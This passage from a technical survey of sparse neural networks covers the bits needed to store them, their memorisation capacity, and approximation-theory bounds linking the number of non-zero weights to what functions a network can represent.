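$$(1-a)\,f_4(x) + a\,f_3(x), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

fits all six points, so the loss is zero along the whole path. But a network computing the mixture needs five units, since the functions share two bends and have three others between them. The number of units goes from four to five and then to three. An L1 penalty stays at 4 throughout and gives no reason to move, while the square roots rise from 4 to 4.45 before falling to 3.41.

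*Sparsifying networks by traversing Geodesics* (2020) proposes finding the shortest path through weight space from the trained network to one with a chosen percentage of zeros. The length of a path is measured by how much the network's outputs change along it. Limiting changes in the outputs is closer to approximate equivalence than keeping the loss constant.

*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, a short project from the AI safety training programme MATS, conjectured that all the networks on a Rashomon ridge share the same essential parts, which it called their skeleton. A Rashomon ridge is a connected region of weight settings that all perform optimally. The reasoning was that small steps at constant loss cannot replace the way a network works, so the sparsest network on the ridge would reveal the skeleton of all the others.

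A commenter objected that a network could use spare units to build a second solution, then gradually turn it up while turning the first one down. The project had considered such networks but thought them unlikely because an optimal network has no unused capacity. The mixture of $f_4$ and $f_3$ is a counterexample, since it has the lowest possible loss at every point of the path while moving from one arrangement of units to another.

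The trials did not support the idea of a shared skeleton either. The team trained two networks on CIFAR-10, continued training them with an L1 penalty, and deleted all weights below a threshold of up to 0.05. The networks became much smaller, and their loss and accuracy generally changed little. To check whether the networks were becoming more alike, the team ran them on handwritten digits, which were not in their training data, and compared their predictions. If the two networks had converged to the same skeleton, their predictions should have matched. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means the predictions point in the same direction, but pruning did not clearly make the two networks more alike.

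The trials were a limited test of the proposal because they used an L1 penalty followed by pruning. This method does not hold the loss constant at each step and may not find the sparsest network on a ridge.

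## How many bits a sparse network takes to store

A file that stores a sparse network has to record the position of each non-zero weight as well as its value, because the same values on different connections give a different network. The file's size therefore depends on more than the number of non-zero weights.

### Values and positions

Suppose $k$ of $N$ possible weights are non-zero and each value takes $b$ bits. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose which ones are non-zero, and it takes the logarithm of that number, in bits, to single one out. The total is about

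$$\log_2\binom{N}{k} + kb .$$

If a network has room for a billion weights and only a million are non-zero, storing their positions takes about 11.4 million bits, and storing their values at 16 bits each takes 16 million. The total is 27.4 million bits, or about 3.4 megabytes. The dense network with a billion weights takes 16 billion bits, so removing 99.9% of the weights makes the file 584 times smaller rather than 1,000 times. A dense network with only a million weights takes 16 million bits and needs no position data, because the order of the values in the file fixes their places. The sparse network takes as much room as a dense one with 1.7 million weights.

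Each position takes 11.4 bits, although the address of one place among a billion takes about 30, because the order of the million addresses does not matter. Ignoring the order saves about 18.5 bits per address. When $k$ is much smaller than $N$, each position takes roughly $\log_2(N/k) + 1.44$ bits, so making $N$ ten times larger with the same $k$ adds only 3.3 bits per non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues give this freedom of position as a reason why a larger model with the same L0 norm can do more.

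Positions take up a larger share of the sparse file when the values are shorter. With 4-bit values, they would make up about three quarters of it. For ternary weights, which are −1, 0 or 1, the distinction between value and position disappears. Each weight takes at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If a third of the weights are zero, the formula gives 0.92 bits per place for the positions and 0.67 for the signs, which add up to the same 1.58.

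### Storage formats

Real formats take more room than this minimum, because a computer has to find the weights quickly. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, give formulas for several of them:

- CSR (compressed sparse row) stores the column number of every non-zero weight, in 16 or 32 bits.
- A bitmask uses one bit per place to mark whether the weight there is zero.
- MACKO, their own format, stores the distance from each non-zero weight to the next, usually in 4 bits. If the distance is too long, it adds a zero to the list as a stepping stone.

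With 2-bit distances, for example, each value MACKO stores can be at most four columns after the previous one. For a row with non-zero weights in columns 2, 5, 12 and 13, it must store an extra zero in column 9, so the file holds five values for four non-zero weights.

These sizes are calculated from the formulas for 16-bit values and shown as a percentage of the dense size. They leave out the markers for where each row starts, and the MACKO figures assume randomly placed weights.

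| Format | 50% non-zero | 10% non-zero | 0.1% non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR, 32-bit column numbers | 150% | 30% | 0.3% |
| CSR, 16-bit column numbers | 100% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Bitmask | 56% | 16% | 6.4% |
| MACKO | 62.5% | 15% | 7.9% |
| Minimum | 56% | 13% | 0.17% |

The best format depends on the sparsity. A bitmask reaches the minimum number of bits when half the weights are zero, but when only 0.1% are nonzero, almost all its bits mark zeros. *Celty* (2026) reports that at 50% sparsity, a bitmask in practice takes closer to 64% of the dense size, about the same as the paper's own format with 4-bit positions.

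Quantization is an alternative to pruning. Storing every weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the file. According to Macko and Boža, pruning has to remove 60% of the weights to save as much with the MACKO format, and 83% with 32-bit CSR.

A more regular pattern of zeros takes fewer bits to record. In the 2:4 pattern, each group of four weights has only six possible arrangements, so recording one takes about 2.6 bits, compared with 4 bits if each weight is independently zero half the time. If a fixed rule determines the whole pattern, the positions take no bits to store.

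### A code for any network

*Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues, 2018) constructs an explicit code that relates the number of weights to the number of bits for networks of any shape. Its connectivity $M$ is the number of non-zero connection weights, excluding biases. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) extends the theory to ReLU networks and includes non-zero biases in the count.

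Bölcskei and colleagues first drop units with no connection leading onward. If a layer has no incoming connections at all, they also drop everything before it, since it cannot affect the output. The rest of the network has at most about $M$ layers and $2M$ units. (Strictly, $M$ in these limits and in the steps below also includes the number of inputs.) The code then has five steps:

1. Write the number of connections as that many ones, followed by a zero. A reader can decode this without knowing its length in advance.
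2. Write the number of layers, using $\log_2 M$ bits.
3. Write the number of inputs and the number of units in each layer, using $\log_2 M + 1$ bits for each.
4. Number all the units. For each one, list the units it feeds into, then write a zero to end the list. Every entry takes $\log_2 M + 1$ bits.
5. Write each unit's bias and outgoing weights in the same order, rounded so that each takes at most about $c\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $c$ is a constant.

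For example, suppose a network has inputs 1 and 2, hidden units 3 and 4, and output 5. Input 1 feeds unit 3, input 2 feeds both hidden units, and both hidden units feed the output. Step 4 produces the list 3, 0, 3, 4, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 0. The last zero represents the output unit's empty list.

Adding up the steps gives at most

$$5M + 4M\log_2 M + 2\log_2 M + 1 + 3M\lceil c\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$$

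bits, which is at most a constant times $M \log M \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of possible places $N$ does not appear, because the code numbers only the units in use.

The code is far from the most compact. For a million connections, the upper bound on the bits it uses for everything except the weights is about 85 million, compared with 11.4 million for the positions in the earlier example. But Bölcskei and colleagues only need to know how fast the code's length grows, which they use to derive a lower bound on the connectivity that a class of functions requires.

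### Why rounding the weights is safe

The code would be useless if rounding ruined the network. Bölcskei and colleagues prove that it changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$ if the rounding is fine enough and four conditions hold:

- The inputs lie in a bounded region.
- The number of layers is fixed.
- Neither the number of connections nor the size of any weight exceeds some fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.
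- The nonlinear function cannot magnify small changes without limit. ReLU and tanh both qualify.

The proof follows the error through the layers. Suppose the rounded weights are multiples of a small number $\delta$, and let $e_\ell$ be the error after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds a new rounding error and magnifies the old one, so

$$e_\ell \le A\,(\delta + e_{\ell-1}).$$

The conditions keep $A$ below a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. Because $L$ is fixed, $A^L$ is also below a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. The error after $L$ layers is at most $L A^L \delta$, so setting $\delta = \varepsilon^m$ with a large enough $m$ keeps this error below $\varepsilon$.

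The number of bits grows slowly with the accuracy. Suppose no weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$ and $m = 4$ is enough. For an error of 0.01, the weights range from −100 to 100 in steps of $10^{-8}$, which takes 35 bits each. For an error of 0.0001, they take 68 bits each, so an error 100 times smaller needs about twice as many bits.

The limit on the size of the weights is essential. Bölcskei and colleagues cite a theorem that, with one specially constructed nonlinear function, a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to within any error $\varepsilon > 0$. With a single input, 39 connections are enough. But the weights must grow faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so storing them takes more and more bits even though the number of connections stays fixed.

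### Working memory and speed

A sparse network can have a small file and still run slowly, because many programs load the zeros and multiply by them. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), a theoretical paper on memorisation, counts zeros as parameters by default, on the grounds that this is closer to how people store matrices in practice.

Whether skipping the zeros saves time depends on the task. When a language model writes one token at a time, it multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector. This takes about one arithmetic operation per byte of weights, while an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics processor (GPU), can do about 80 in the time it moves one byte. So the speed depends mostly on the size of the stored matrix. Macko and Boža pruned half the weights of Meta's Llama2-7B, and their format cut memory use and running time by a factor of 1.5. With cuSPARSE, the usual library for sparse matrices,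 multiplication at this sparsity was slower than with the zeros left in.

In training, the GPU applies each weight to many tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the main limit on speed. GPUs do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply whole rectangular blocks, zeros included. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its Tensor Cores and 60 trillion in its general-purpose cores. If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains only about 33 non-zero ones, so nearly all the work on it is wasted. They found that the general-purpose cores were faster only when less than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

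The 2:4 pattern suits newer Tensor Cores, but in one set of tests the gain was generally below the theoretical factor of two. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts irregular sparsity to this hardware by putting as many weights as possible into 2:4 blocks. It moves others into spare slots and stores the remainder, typically under 1% of the data, in CSR. Gao and colleagues doubt that even specialised chips could make scattered zeros as efficient as dense blocks, because routing every weight individually takes extra chip area.

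Training also needs memory for weights that are currently zero. Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights after every step, so they need a gradient for every place to determine which zeros should become nonzero again. Adam also keeps two running averages for each place. If each of these three numbers takes 32 bits, a model with a billion places needs 12 gigabytes for them, while the finished sparse file in the earlier example takes 3.4 megabytes.

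When Gao and colleagues kept Adam's averages only for the most important weights, training became noticeably worse. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

### How much training data a network can memorise

Memory can also mean the amount of training data that a network retains. The file size limits this amount, because a network cannot retain more bits about its data than its weights contain.

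*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models retain by training small GPT-style transformers on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 704 bits at 11 bits per token. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of $2^{-100}$, one can encode it in 100 bits using the model, so the model has memorised the other 604.

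Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits for datasets of increasing size until the total stopped growing. For models with 16-bit weights, the total levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, about 22% of the space the weights occupied. Using 32-bit weights doubled the space but raised the average only to 3.83. They treat these figures as lower bounds because training may not find the weights that memorise the most.

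Other set-ups give different numbers:

- Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured about 2 bits per parameter on invented biographies, even after 1,000 exposures to each fact.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 for small transformers that had to memorise random labels.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 for a small set of extra weights trained on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The true capacity may be higher, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading.

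There is therefore no single constant that one could multiply by the number of non-zero weights.

Rounding a network's weights to fewer bits gives some idea of how much of their storage is spare. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a trained model's weights to 8 bits barely affected its stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits more than halved it. They suggested that good 4-bit models might need to be quantized during training.

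*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) compared the capacity of ternary and 16-bit models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters. With a standard training schedule, ternary models kept 36% of the capacity of a 16-bit model at the smallest size and only 6% at the largest. Part of this shortfall came from the schedule, because the larger ternary models first learned many facts and then lost most of them as the learning rate fell. Keeping the learning rate high until the last tenth of training raised capacity by a factor of 2.7 at 25 million parameters and 4.3 at 50 million. Perplexity, the usual measure, would have hidden much of the loss. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model's perplexity was only 1.58 times that of the 16-bit model, although its capacity was 11 times smaller.

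### Whether sparsity changes memorisation

No published test appears to measure how the number of bits a language model memorises per parameter changes as its weights become sparser. The result is hard to predict because it is unclear whether training can use the positions of the non-zero weights to hold data. In the example with a billion places, each non-zero weight takes 27.4 bits to store, including its position. If only the values held data, at the rate Morris and colleagues found, the network would memorise about 3.5 bits per non-zero weight. If position bits were as useful as value bits, it would memorise about 6.

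The positions of the remaining weights can in principle hold data. *Learning by dilution in a Neural Network* studies a single-layer network with $N$ fixed random weights. Choosing which weights to remove is enough to store a number of patterns proportional to $N$.

*No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) reports the closest experiment on trained networks. It defines an effective parameter count as roughly the number of non-zero weights plus the information that the mask contains about the training data. This information is at most $\log_2\binom{N}{k}$, which is also the number of bits needed to store the positions. A mask chosen without looking at the data takes as much room in the file but adds nothing to the effective count.

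Kumar and colleagues trained small classifiers on Gaussian data with random labels and on noisy images, then measured accuracy on the training set rather than bits. With the same number of non-zero weights, networks pruned by the lottery-ticket method memorised more than networks pruned before training. This fits the paper's theory, but some masks may also be easier to train.

Pruning can raise a network's capacity per remaining weight while lowering its total capacity. Miyoshi and Okada describe this in *Storage Capacity Diverges with Synaptic Efficiency in an Associative Memory Model*, which studies networks that recall stored patterns. They then add connections with time delays to keep the number of connections constant, which gives more possible positions to choose from. As the delays get longer, capacity approaches a fixed limit with random pruning, but with systematic pruning it grows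 without limit, as the logarithm of the longest delay. The number of bits needed to record the connections' positions also grows logarithmically with the number of possible positions.

A sparse enough network cannot memorise random labels. *SNIP* (2018) removed 99% of the weights of a small image classifier, LeNet-5-Caffe, and found that it could still learn the true labels of MNIST digits but not random ones. Random labels for 60,000 images contain about 199,000 bits, and only about 4,300 of the network's 431,000 weights remained. Each weight would have had to store 46 bits, more than a 32-bit number can hold. The choice of which weights to keep could not store information about the random labels, because SNIP made it using the true ones.

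*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that removing redundant attention heads made language models (GPT-2-XL and Pythia) repeat fewer training passages word for word. But the method removes whole heads rather than scattered weights, and a model may retain information about a passage it no longer repeats.

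## What functions can be represented with few non-zero weights

The number of bits it takes to store a sparse network also limits what the network can compute, because different functions need different files and there is a limited number of files of a given length. Bölcskei and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the number of non-zero weights, and construct networks that reach it.

### The best error with M connections

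Let $f$ be a function that we want a network to reproduce. Bölcskei and colleagues define its best $M$-edge approximation error as the smallest error that any network with at most $M$ non-zero connections can achieve:

$$\Gamma_M(f) = \inf_{\Phi\,:\,\mathcal{M}(\Phi) \le M} \|f - \Phi\| .$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(\Phi)$ is the connectivity of the network $\Phi$, and the infimum is the smallest error, or the value the errors approach if no network attains it. The network may have any number of layers and any arrangement of connections. For inputs in the unit square or cube, the error is the root-mean-square difference between the target function and the network's output. For example, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so four connections are enough for zero error.

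Networks can only approximate most functions, so the useful quantity is how fast the error falls as the number of connections $M$ grows. For a class of functions, the rate is the largest $\gamma$ such that the error for the hardest function in the class shrinks at least about as fast as $M^{-\gamma}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}$ connections, so ten times the accuracy takes about 3.2 times the connections if $\gamma = 2$, ten times if $\gamma = 1$, and a hundred times if $\gamma = 1/2$. No training method can beat this rate, because it is defined using the best network of each size.

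### Information hidden in large weights

The definition is useless without a further condition, because the rate would be infinite for every class. With the specially constructed nonlinear function from the previous section, $21d^2 + 15d + 3$ connections are enough to approximate any continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy.

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give a simpler formula with the same property:

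$$f(x) \approx \theta_1 \cos\big(\theta_2 \cos(\lfloor \theta_3 x \rfloor)\big), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. By adjusting only these three parameters, one can come as close as one likes to any continuous function of one input.

The innermost part divides the interval into steps, 100 of them when $\theta_3 = 100$ (ignoring the endpoint $x = 1$), and the formula has a constant height on each. The parameter $\theta_1$ sets the overall scale, and $\theta_2$ determines the individual heights. As $\theta_2$ increases, the angles $\theta_2\cos(0)$, $\theta_2\cos(1)$, $\theta_2\cos(2)$ and so on change at unrelated rates, so their cosines eventually come close to any list of heights between −1 and 1. But getting 100 heights right to within 0.01 would typically require a $\theta_2$ with around 200 digits, so although the formula has only three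 parameters, one of them in effect stores the whole function.

*Optimal Approximation with Sparse Neural Networks and Applications* (Hong, 2021) describes a similar trick that needs no network. The trick is to list every finite sum of sine and cosine waves whose coefficients are fractions. Some entry on the list approximates any given continuous function on an interval as closely as desired. The information is in the entry's position on the list, which can be an enormous number.

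Bölcskei and colleagues rule out such tricks by fixing the number of layers and allowing no weight above some fixed power of $M$, the same kind of limits that made rounding safe in the previous section. Elbrächter and colleagues limit the weights in the same way but let the number of layers grow as a power of $\log M$. The bounds below all assume limits of this kind.

### From bits to connections

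The description complexity $B(\varepsilon)$ of a class of functions is the number of bits needed to describe any function in the class to within an error of $\varepsilon$. It is $\log_2$ of the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the class, where a ball contains all functions within $\varepsilon$ of its centre. This is because naming a ball that contains a function is enough to describe the function to within $\varepsilon$. For many classes, $B(\varepsilon)$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^*$ is called the optimal exponent.

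Now suppose that for every function in the class, some network with $M$ connections comes within $\varepsilon$ of it. After rounding the weights, the code from the previous section writes each network in at most a constant times $M \log M \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and the error is at most $2\varepsilon$. The networks therefore provide a way of describing the class, and they cannot use fewer bits than the shortest possible description:

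$$C\,M \log M \,\log(1/\varepsilon) \;\ge\; B(2\varepsilon) .$$

For example, if a class takes a million bits to describe at some accuracy, and the code uses 50 bits per connection, then networks with fewer than 20,000 connections cannot reach that accuracy for every function in the class.

Logarithms grow more slowly than any positive power, so $M$ must grow almost as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma^*}$. The rate therefore cannot exceed $\gamma^*$, whatever the architecture or training method.

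### Smoothness and dimension

We can estimate the optimal exponent for smooth functions by counting bumps. Suppose the functions are defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and their slope is never steeper than 1. We can divide the interval into ten equal cells and put a triangular bump of height 0.05 in each, pointing either up or down. This gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions, and any two of them differ by 0.1 somewhere. To keep the maximum error below 0.05, each function therefore needs a different description, which takes ten bits.

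With two inputs, there are 10 × 10 cells, so the same accuracy takes 100 bits. With 20 inputs, it takes $10^{20}$ bits. In general, $n$ cells along each of $d$ dimensions take $n^d$ bits.

Smoother functions allow only smaller bumps. Say that a class has smoothness $s$ if it limits the size of the first $s$ derivatives. Squeezing a bump to $1/n$ of its width multiplies its $s$-th derivative by $n^s$, so its height must shrink to about $n^{-s}$ to stay within the limit. An error of $\varepsilon = n^{-s}$ therefore takes about $n^d = \varepsilon^{-d/s}$ bits, and the optimal exponent is

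$$\gamma^* = \frac{s}{d}.$$

This argument shows that at least this many bits are necessary, and a classical theorem cited by Mao and Xu shows that a constant multiple of that number is enough. The theorem uses root-mean-square error rather than maximum error, but the exponent is the same.

Here are some examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponents for jumps and for cartoon-like images come from Elbrächter and colleagues.

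| Class of functions | Optimal exponent | Increase in weights for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness 2, one input | 2 | about 3 times |
| Smoothness 2, two inputs | 1 | 10 times |
| Smoothness 2, 20 inputs | 0.1 | 10 billion times |
| Smoothness 20, 20 inputs | 1 | 10 times |
| One input, with jumps of limited total size | 1 | 10 times |
| Cartoon-like images with smoothness 2 | 1 | 10 times |

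The third row shows the curse of dimensionality, but it describes the hardest functions in the class. A particular function can need far fewer connections. For example, a function of 20 inputs that ignores 18 of them needs no more connections than a function of two inputs. A trained network also computes one particular function, so the theorem does not give the size of its sparsest equivalent, or even show that a sparser equivalent exists.

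A smaller class can also have a better exponent with the same number of inputs. Bölcskei and colleagues sketch how their results extend to functions on a curved surface inside a larger space, with the surface's dimension replacing $d$. If all the inputs that matter lie on a two-dimensional surface in a 20-dimensional space, functions with smoothness 2 have an exponent of 1 instead of 0.1.

The Barron space, another example Mao and Xu discuss, consists roughly of weighted averages of single hidden units with a limit on the total weight. For ReLU units, networks with one hidden layer and $N$ parameters reach an error of about $N^{-1/2 - 3/(2d)}$. With 20 inputs, reducing the error tenfold takes about 55 times as many parameters, instead of ten billion times as many. Mao and Xu point out that the class's description complexity gives exactly the same exponent. The advantage therefore comes from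 choosing a simpler class of functions rather than from the networks, although people often cite such rates as evidence that neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality.

### Reaching the bound by imitating wavelets

The lower bound would be of little use if real networks needed far more connections. To show that it is achievable, Bölcskei and colleagues borrow from signal processing, where a standard way to compress a function is to write it as a sum of a few simple pieces:

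$$f \approx c_1\varphi_1 + c_2\varphi_2 + \cdots + c_M\varphi_M .$$

The pieces come from a fixed dictionary. In a wavelet dictionary, they are copies of one small wave at different positions and scales. Wide copies capture broad trends, and narrow ones add fine detail only where the function has it. For many classes of functions, mathematicians know a dictionary that makes the approximation error fall at the best possible rate as $M$ grows.

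A network can imitate such a sum if it can build each piece from a limited number of connections. With ReLU units, a triangular bump in one dimension takes three units:

$$t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) .$$

It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and returns to 0 at $x = 2$. One more layer combines two of these into a bump on the plane:

$$\varphi(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(t(x_1) + t(x_2) - 1\big) .$$

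This function equals 1 at (1, 1) and is zero unless both inputs are close to 1. It takes 13 connections: six into the first layer, six into the second and one to the output.

Moving or squeezing the bump changes the values of the weights but not their number. Tilting it connects every first-layer unit to both inputs, which raises the number to 19. Subtracting a shifted copy, as in $\varphi(x_1, x_2) - \varphi(x_1 - 1, x_2)$, doubles the number of connections and gives a wave with an average of zero, which a wavelet must have.

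We can build a network for the whole sum by placing the pieces side by side and adding their outputs with weights $c_1, \dots, c_M$. If each piece takes at most $R$ connections, the network has at most $RM$. Because $R$ stays the same as $M$ grows, the network's error falls at the same rate as the dictionary's. So if the dictionary achieves the optimal rate for a class of functions, networks do too.

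Bölcskei and colleagues prove this for any dictionary made by shifting, stretching and tilting copies of a suitable function, if the network's nonlinear function is either a smoothed ReLU or one of a family of functions that grow like a power of their input. Elbrächter and colleagues' version for ordinary ReLU networks also covers dictionaries of short bursts of oscillation, which suit sound-like signals. The same kind of network can match all of these dictionaries, even though each dictionary represents some classes of functions well and others poorly.

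### Images with edges

Cartoon-like functions are an instructive case. Each describes an image with two regions separated by a smooth curve. The brightness varies smoothly within each region but can jump at the curve. A classifier that sorts points in a plane into two categories has a similar form.

If the regions and the curve all have smoothness $\beta$, for $\beta$ between 1 and 2, the optimal exponent is $\beta/2$. Functions of two inputs with smoothness $\beta$ and no jump have the same optimal exponent, so the jump does not affect it. Bölcskei and colleagues prove that networks can reach this exponent.

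The right dictionary is essential here, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the edge has length 1 and the brightness jumps by 1 across it. Covering the edge with 100 squares of side 0.01 leaves an area of 0.01 in which the approximation may be wrong, so the error is about $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. But over a length of 0.01, a smooth curve departs from a straight line by about 0.0001. A hundred tilted strips, each 0.01 long and 0.0001 wide, can therefore cover the same edge with an error of about $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$. Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many squares but only ten times as many strips.

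Ordinary wavelets resemble the squares, while shearlets, the dictionary in Bölcskei and colleagues' proof, resemble the strips. A network can make either, because the first layer of each piece can stretch and tilt its inputs. With a smoothed ReLU, two hidden layers are enough.

### Squaring a number with a deep network

Depth matters more when a function has a pattern that repeats at many scales. The standard example is $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The construction, which Elbrächter and colleagues use as the basis for much of their theory, starts from a single tooth:

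$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) .$$

It rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back over the second. If one applies $g$ to its own output, the result passes through the full range twice and has two teeth. Applying it $k$ times gives a sawtooth $g_k$ with $2^{k-1}$ teeth. Subtracting these sawtooths from a straight line, with weights that shrink by a factor of four each time, gives the approximation

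$$x^2 \approx x - \frac{g_1(x)}{4} - \frac{g_2(x)}{16} - \cdots - \frac{g_m(x)}{4^m} .$$

With one sawtooth, the result is exact at 0, ½ and 1, with straight lines in between. At $x = \tfrac14$ it gives 0.125 instead of 0.0625, an error of 1/16. The second sawtooth corrects the values at ¼ and ¾, and the largest remaining error is 1/64. Each step halves the spacing between the exact points, and a straight line between two points on $x^2$ a distance $h$ apart is off by at most $h^2/4$. After $m$ steps, $h = 2^{-m}$ and the error is

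$$2^{-2m-2} .$$

The network needs only three units per hidden layer. Two compute the next sawtooth from the previous one, and the third stores the running total. With $m$ steps, the network has $8m - 1$ non-zero weights, including biases. For ten steps, 79 non-zero weights produce 1,024 straight pieces and an error of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

A network with one hidden layer needs a separate unit for each bend. The smallest possible maximum error with $n$ straight pieces is $1/(8n^2)$, so matching the deep network takes at least 725 pieces and more than 2,000 non-zero weights. Cutting the error to a quarter takes eight more non-zero weights in the deep network but doubles the number in the shallow one.

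The deep network is sparser but may not be easier to understand, and the theorems about connectivity do not measure this. A single weight in one of its early layers affects hundreds of pieces at once, whereas each unit in the wide network adds one bend that a person could point to on a graph.

Once a network can square numbers, it can also multiply them, because

$$xy = \tfrac14\big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big) .$$

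A network that can approximate products can also approximate polynomials, and through them many other functions. Elbrächter and colleagues show that for polynomials, sine waves and some other very smooth functions, the number of non-zero weights only has to grow as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is consistent with the limit of $s/d$ because that limit applies to a whole class of functions at once, whereas a single function known in advance, such as $x^2$, takes no bits to describe.

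### How much depth can help

*Approximation Spaces of Deep Neural Networks* (Gribonval, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2019) shows that ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot reach this speed for any nonzero function that has three continuous derivatives and is zero outside a bounded region. If a network has $L$ layers of weights and $n$ connections, its error on such a function cannot fall faster than $n^{-2\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. With one hidden layer, $L = 2$ and the limit is $n^{-2}$, which is also the rate of the shallow network for $x^2$. With three hidden layers, the limit is $n^{-4}$.

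Gribonval and colleagues find that deep enough networks can approximate some very rough functions, as well as smooth ones, with few non-zero weights. An extreme example from Elbrächter and colleagues is the Weierstrass function, a continuous curve so jagged that it has no slope at any point. Its jaggedness repeats at ever smaller scales, and a deep network can approximate it with an error that falls exponentially as the number of non-zero weights grows.

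Some networks exceed the limit of $s/d$ when one counts parameters, but Mao and Xu conclude that no method beats the classical rates when one counts bits. They discuss ReLU networks of fixed width, with depth proportional to $N$, whose error on functions of smoothness $s$ falls as $N^{-2s/d}$. With $s = 2$ and $d = 2$, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes only about 3.2 times as many parameters. Describing the class to that accuracy still takes ten times as many bits, so each parameter must hold about 3.2 times as many. The connectivity theorem doesn't cover these networks because it relies on limited depth to keep the number of bits per weight small.

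### Dense networks and transformers

The results so far concern how few connections are enough. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2026) asks instead whether spreading a computation over many weak connections limits what a network can represent. In the networks it studies, the sum entering each unit is divided by a number proportional to the size of the network, and no weight may exceed a fixed limit $B$. In a layer with thousands of units, no single connection can then have much effect. A unit that copies one unit from the previous layer would need a weight that grows with the size of the network, eventually exceeding $B$.

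Under these conditions, and further conditions on the number of inputs, they prove that networks of a fixed depth cannot approximate every function with slope at most 1, however wide the networks are. The proof treats the network as a graph and uses a theorem from graph theory to show that a smaller network can approximate it. For any given accuracy, the smaller network's size has a fixed limit, so widening the original eventually stops helping.

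Rauchwerger and colleagues take this as a reason to use sparse connections. But their definition of a dense network depends on the size of the weights as well as on how many are non-zero. The theorem would not apply to a network with no zero weights if a few of its weights were large enough to dominate. The result shows that some connections must be strong, but not that the others must be exactly zero.

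Recent work applies approximation theory to transformers, mostly for purposes other than finding how few non-zero weights a function needs. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) derives bounds on how well transformers can approximate functions. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (2026) concerns the amount of training data. The minimax rate is the fastest that any method's worst-case error can fall as the number of examples grows.

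*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) is closer to the theory above, because it bounds the description complexity of a family of transformers and proves that one of them approximates the target. But its bound depends on the total number of weights, including those that are zero, so it does not show how few non-zero weights a transformer needs.

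### What gradient descent finds

These constructions show that a good sparse network exists, but training may not find it. The sawtooth network is especially fragile. Halving the outgoing weights of each tooth lowers its peak from 1 to ½. Applying the shorter tooth to its own output then changes nothing, so ten layers produce one tooth instead of 512. Elbrächter and colleagues note that the number of straight pieces in trained networks generally does not grow exponentially with depth, though it does in their construction. They call it a major open problem to work out how much this matters for their theory.

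Bölcskei and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the best rate. They fixed the arrangement of connections in advance, as a sum of small ReLU subnetworks like the bump $\varphi$ above, so training did not have to discover a sparse one. They also fixed the second layer's weights, and used stochastic gradient descent to train the first and last layers on points from a square grid.

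The first target function jumps across a straight line. The error fell faster than exponentially as the number of connections grew, which is plausible because a straight edge takes only a few numbers to describe. Each subnetwork that Bölcskei and colleagues examined had become a ridge, constant in one direction and varying in the other, and the ridges lined up with the target.

The second target was a cartoon-like image with a curved edge, for which theory predicts an error proportional to $1/M$. When Bölcskei and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, the error did not fall nearly this fast. They then trained one large network with about 10,000 connections, applied an L1 penalty to the weights of its last layer, and kept only the subnetworks with the largest weights. The error of the resulting networks fell roughly as $1/M$.

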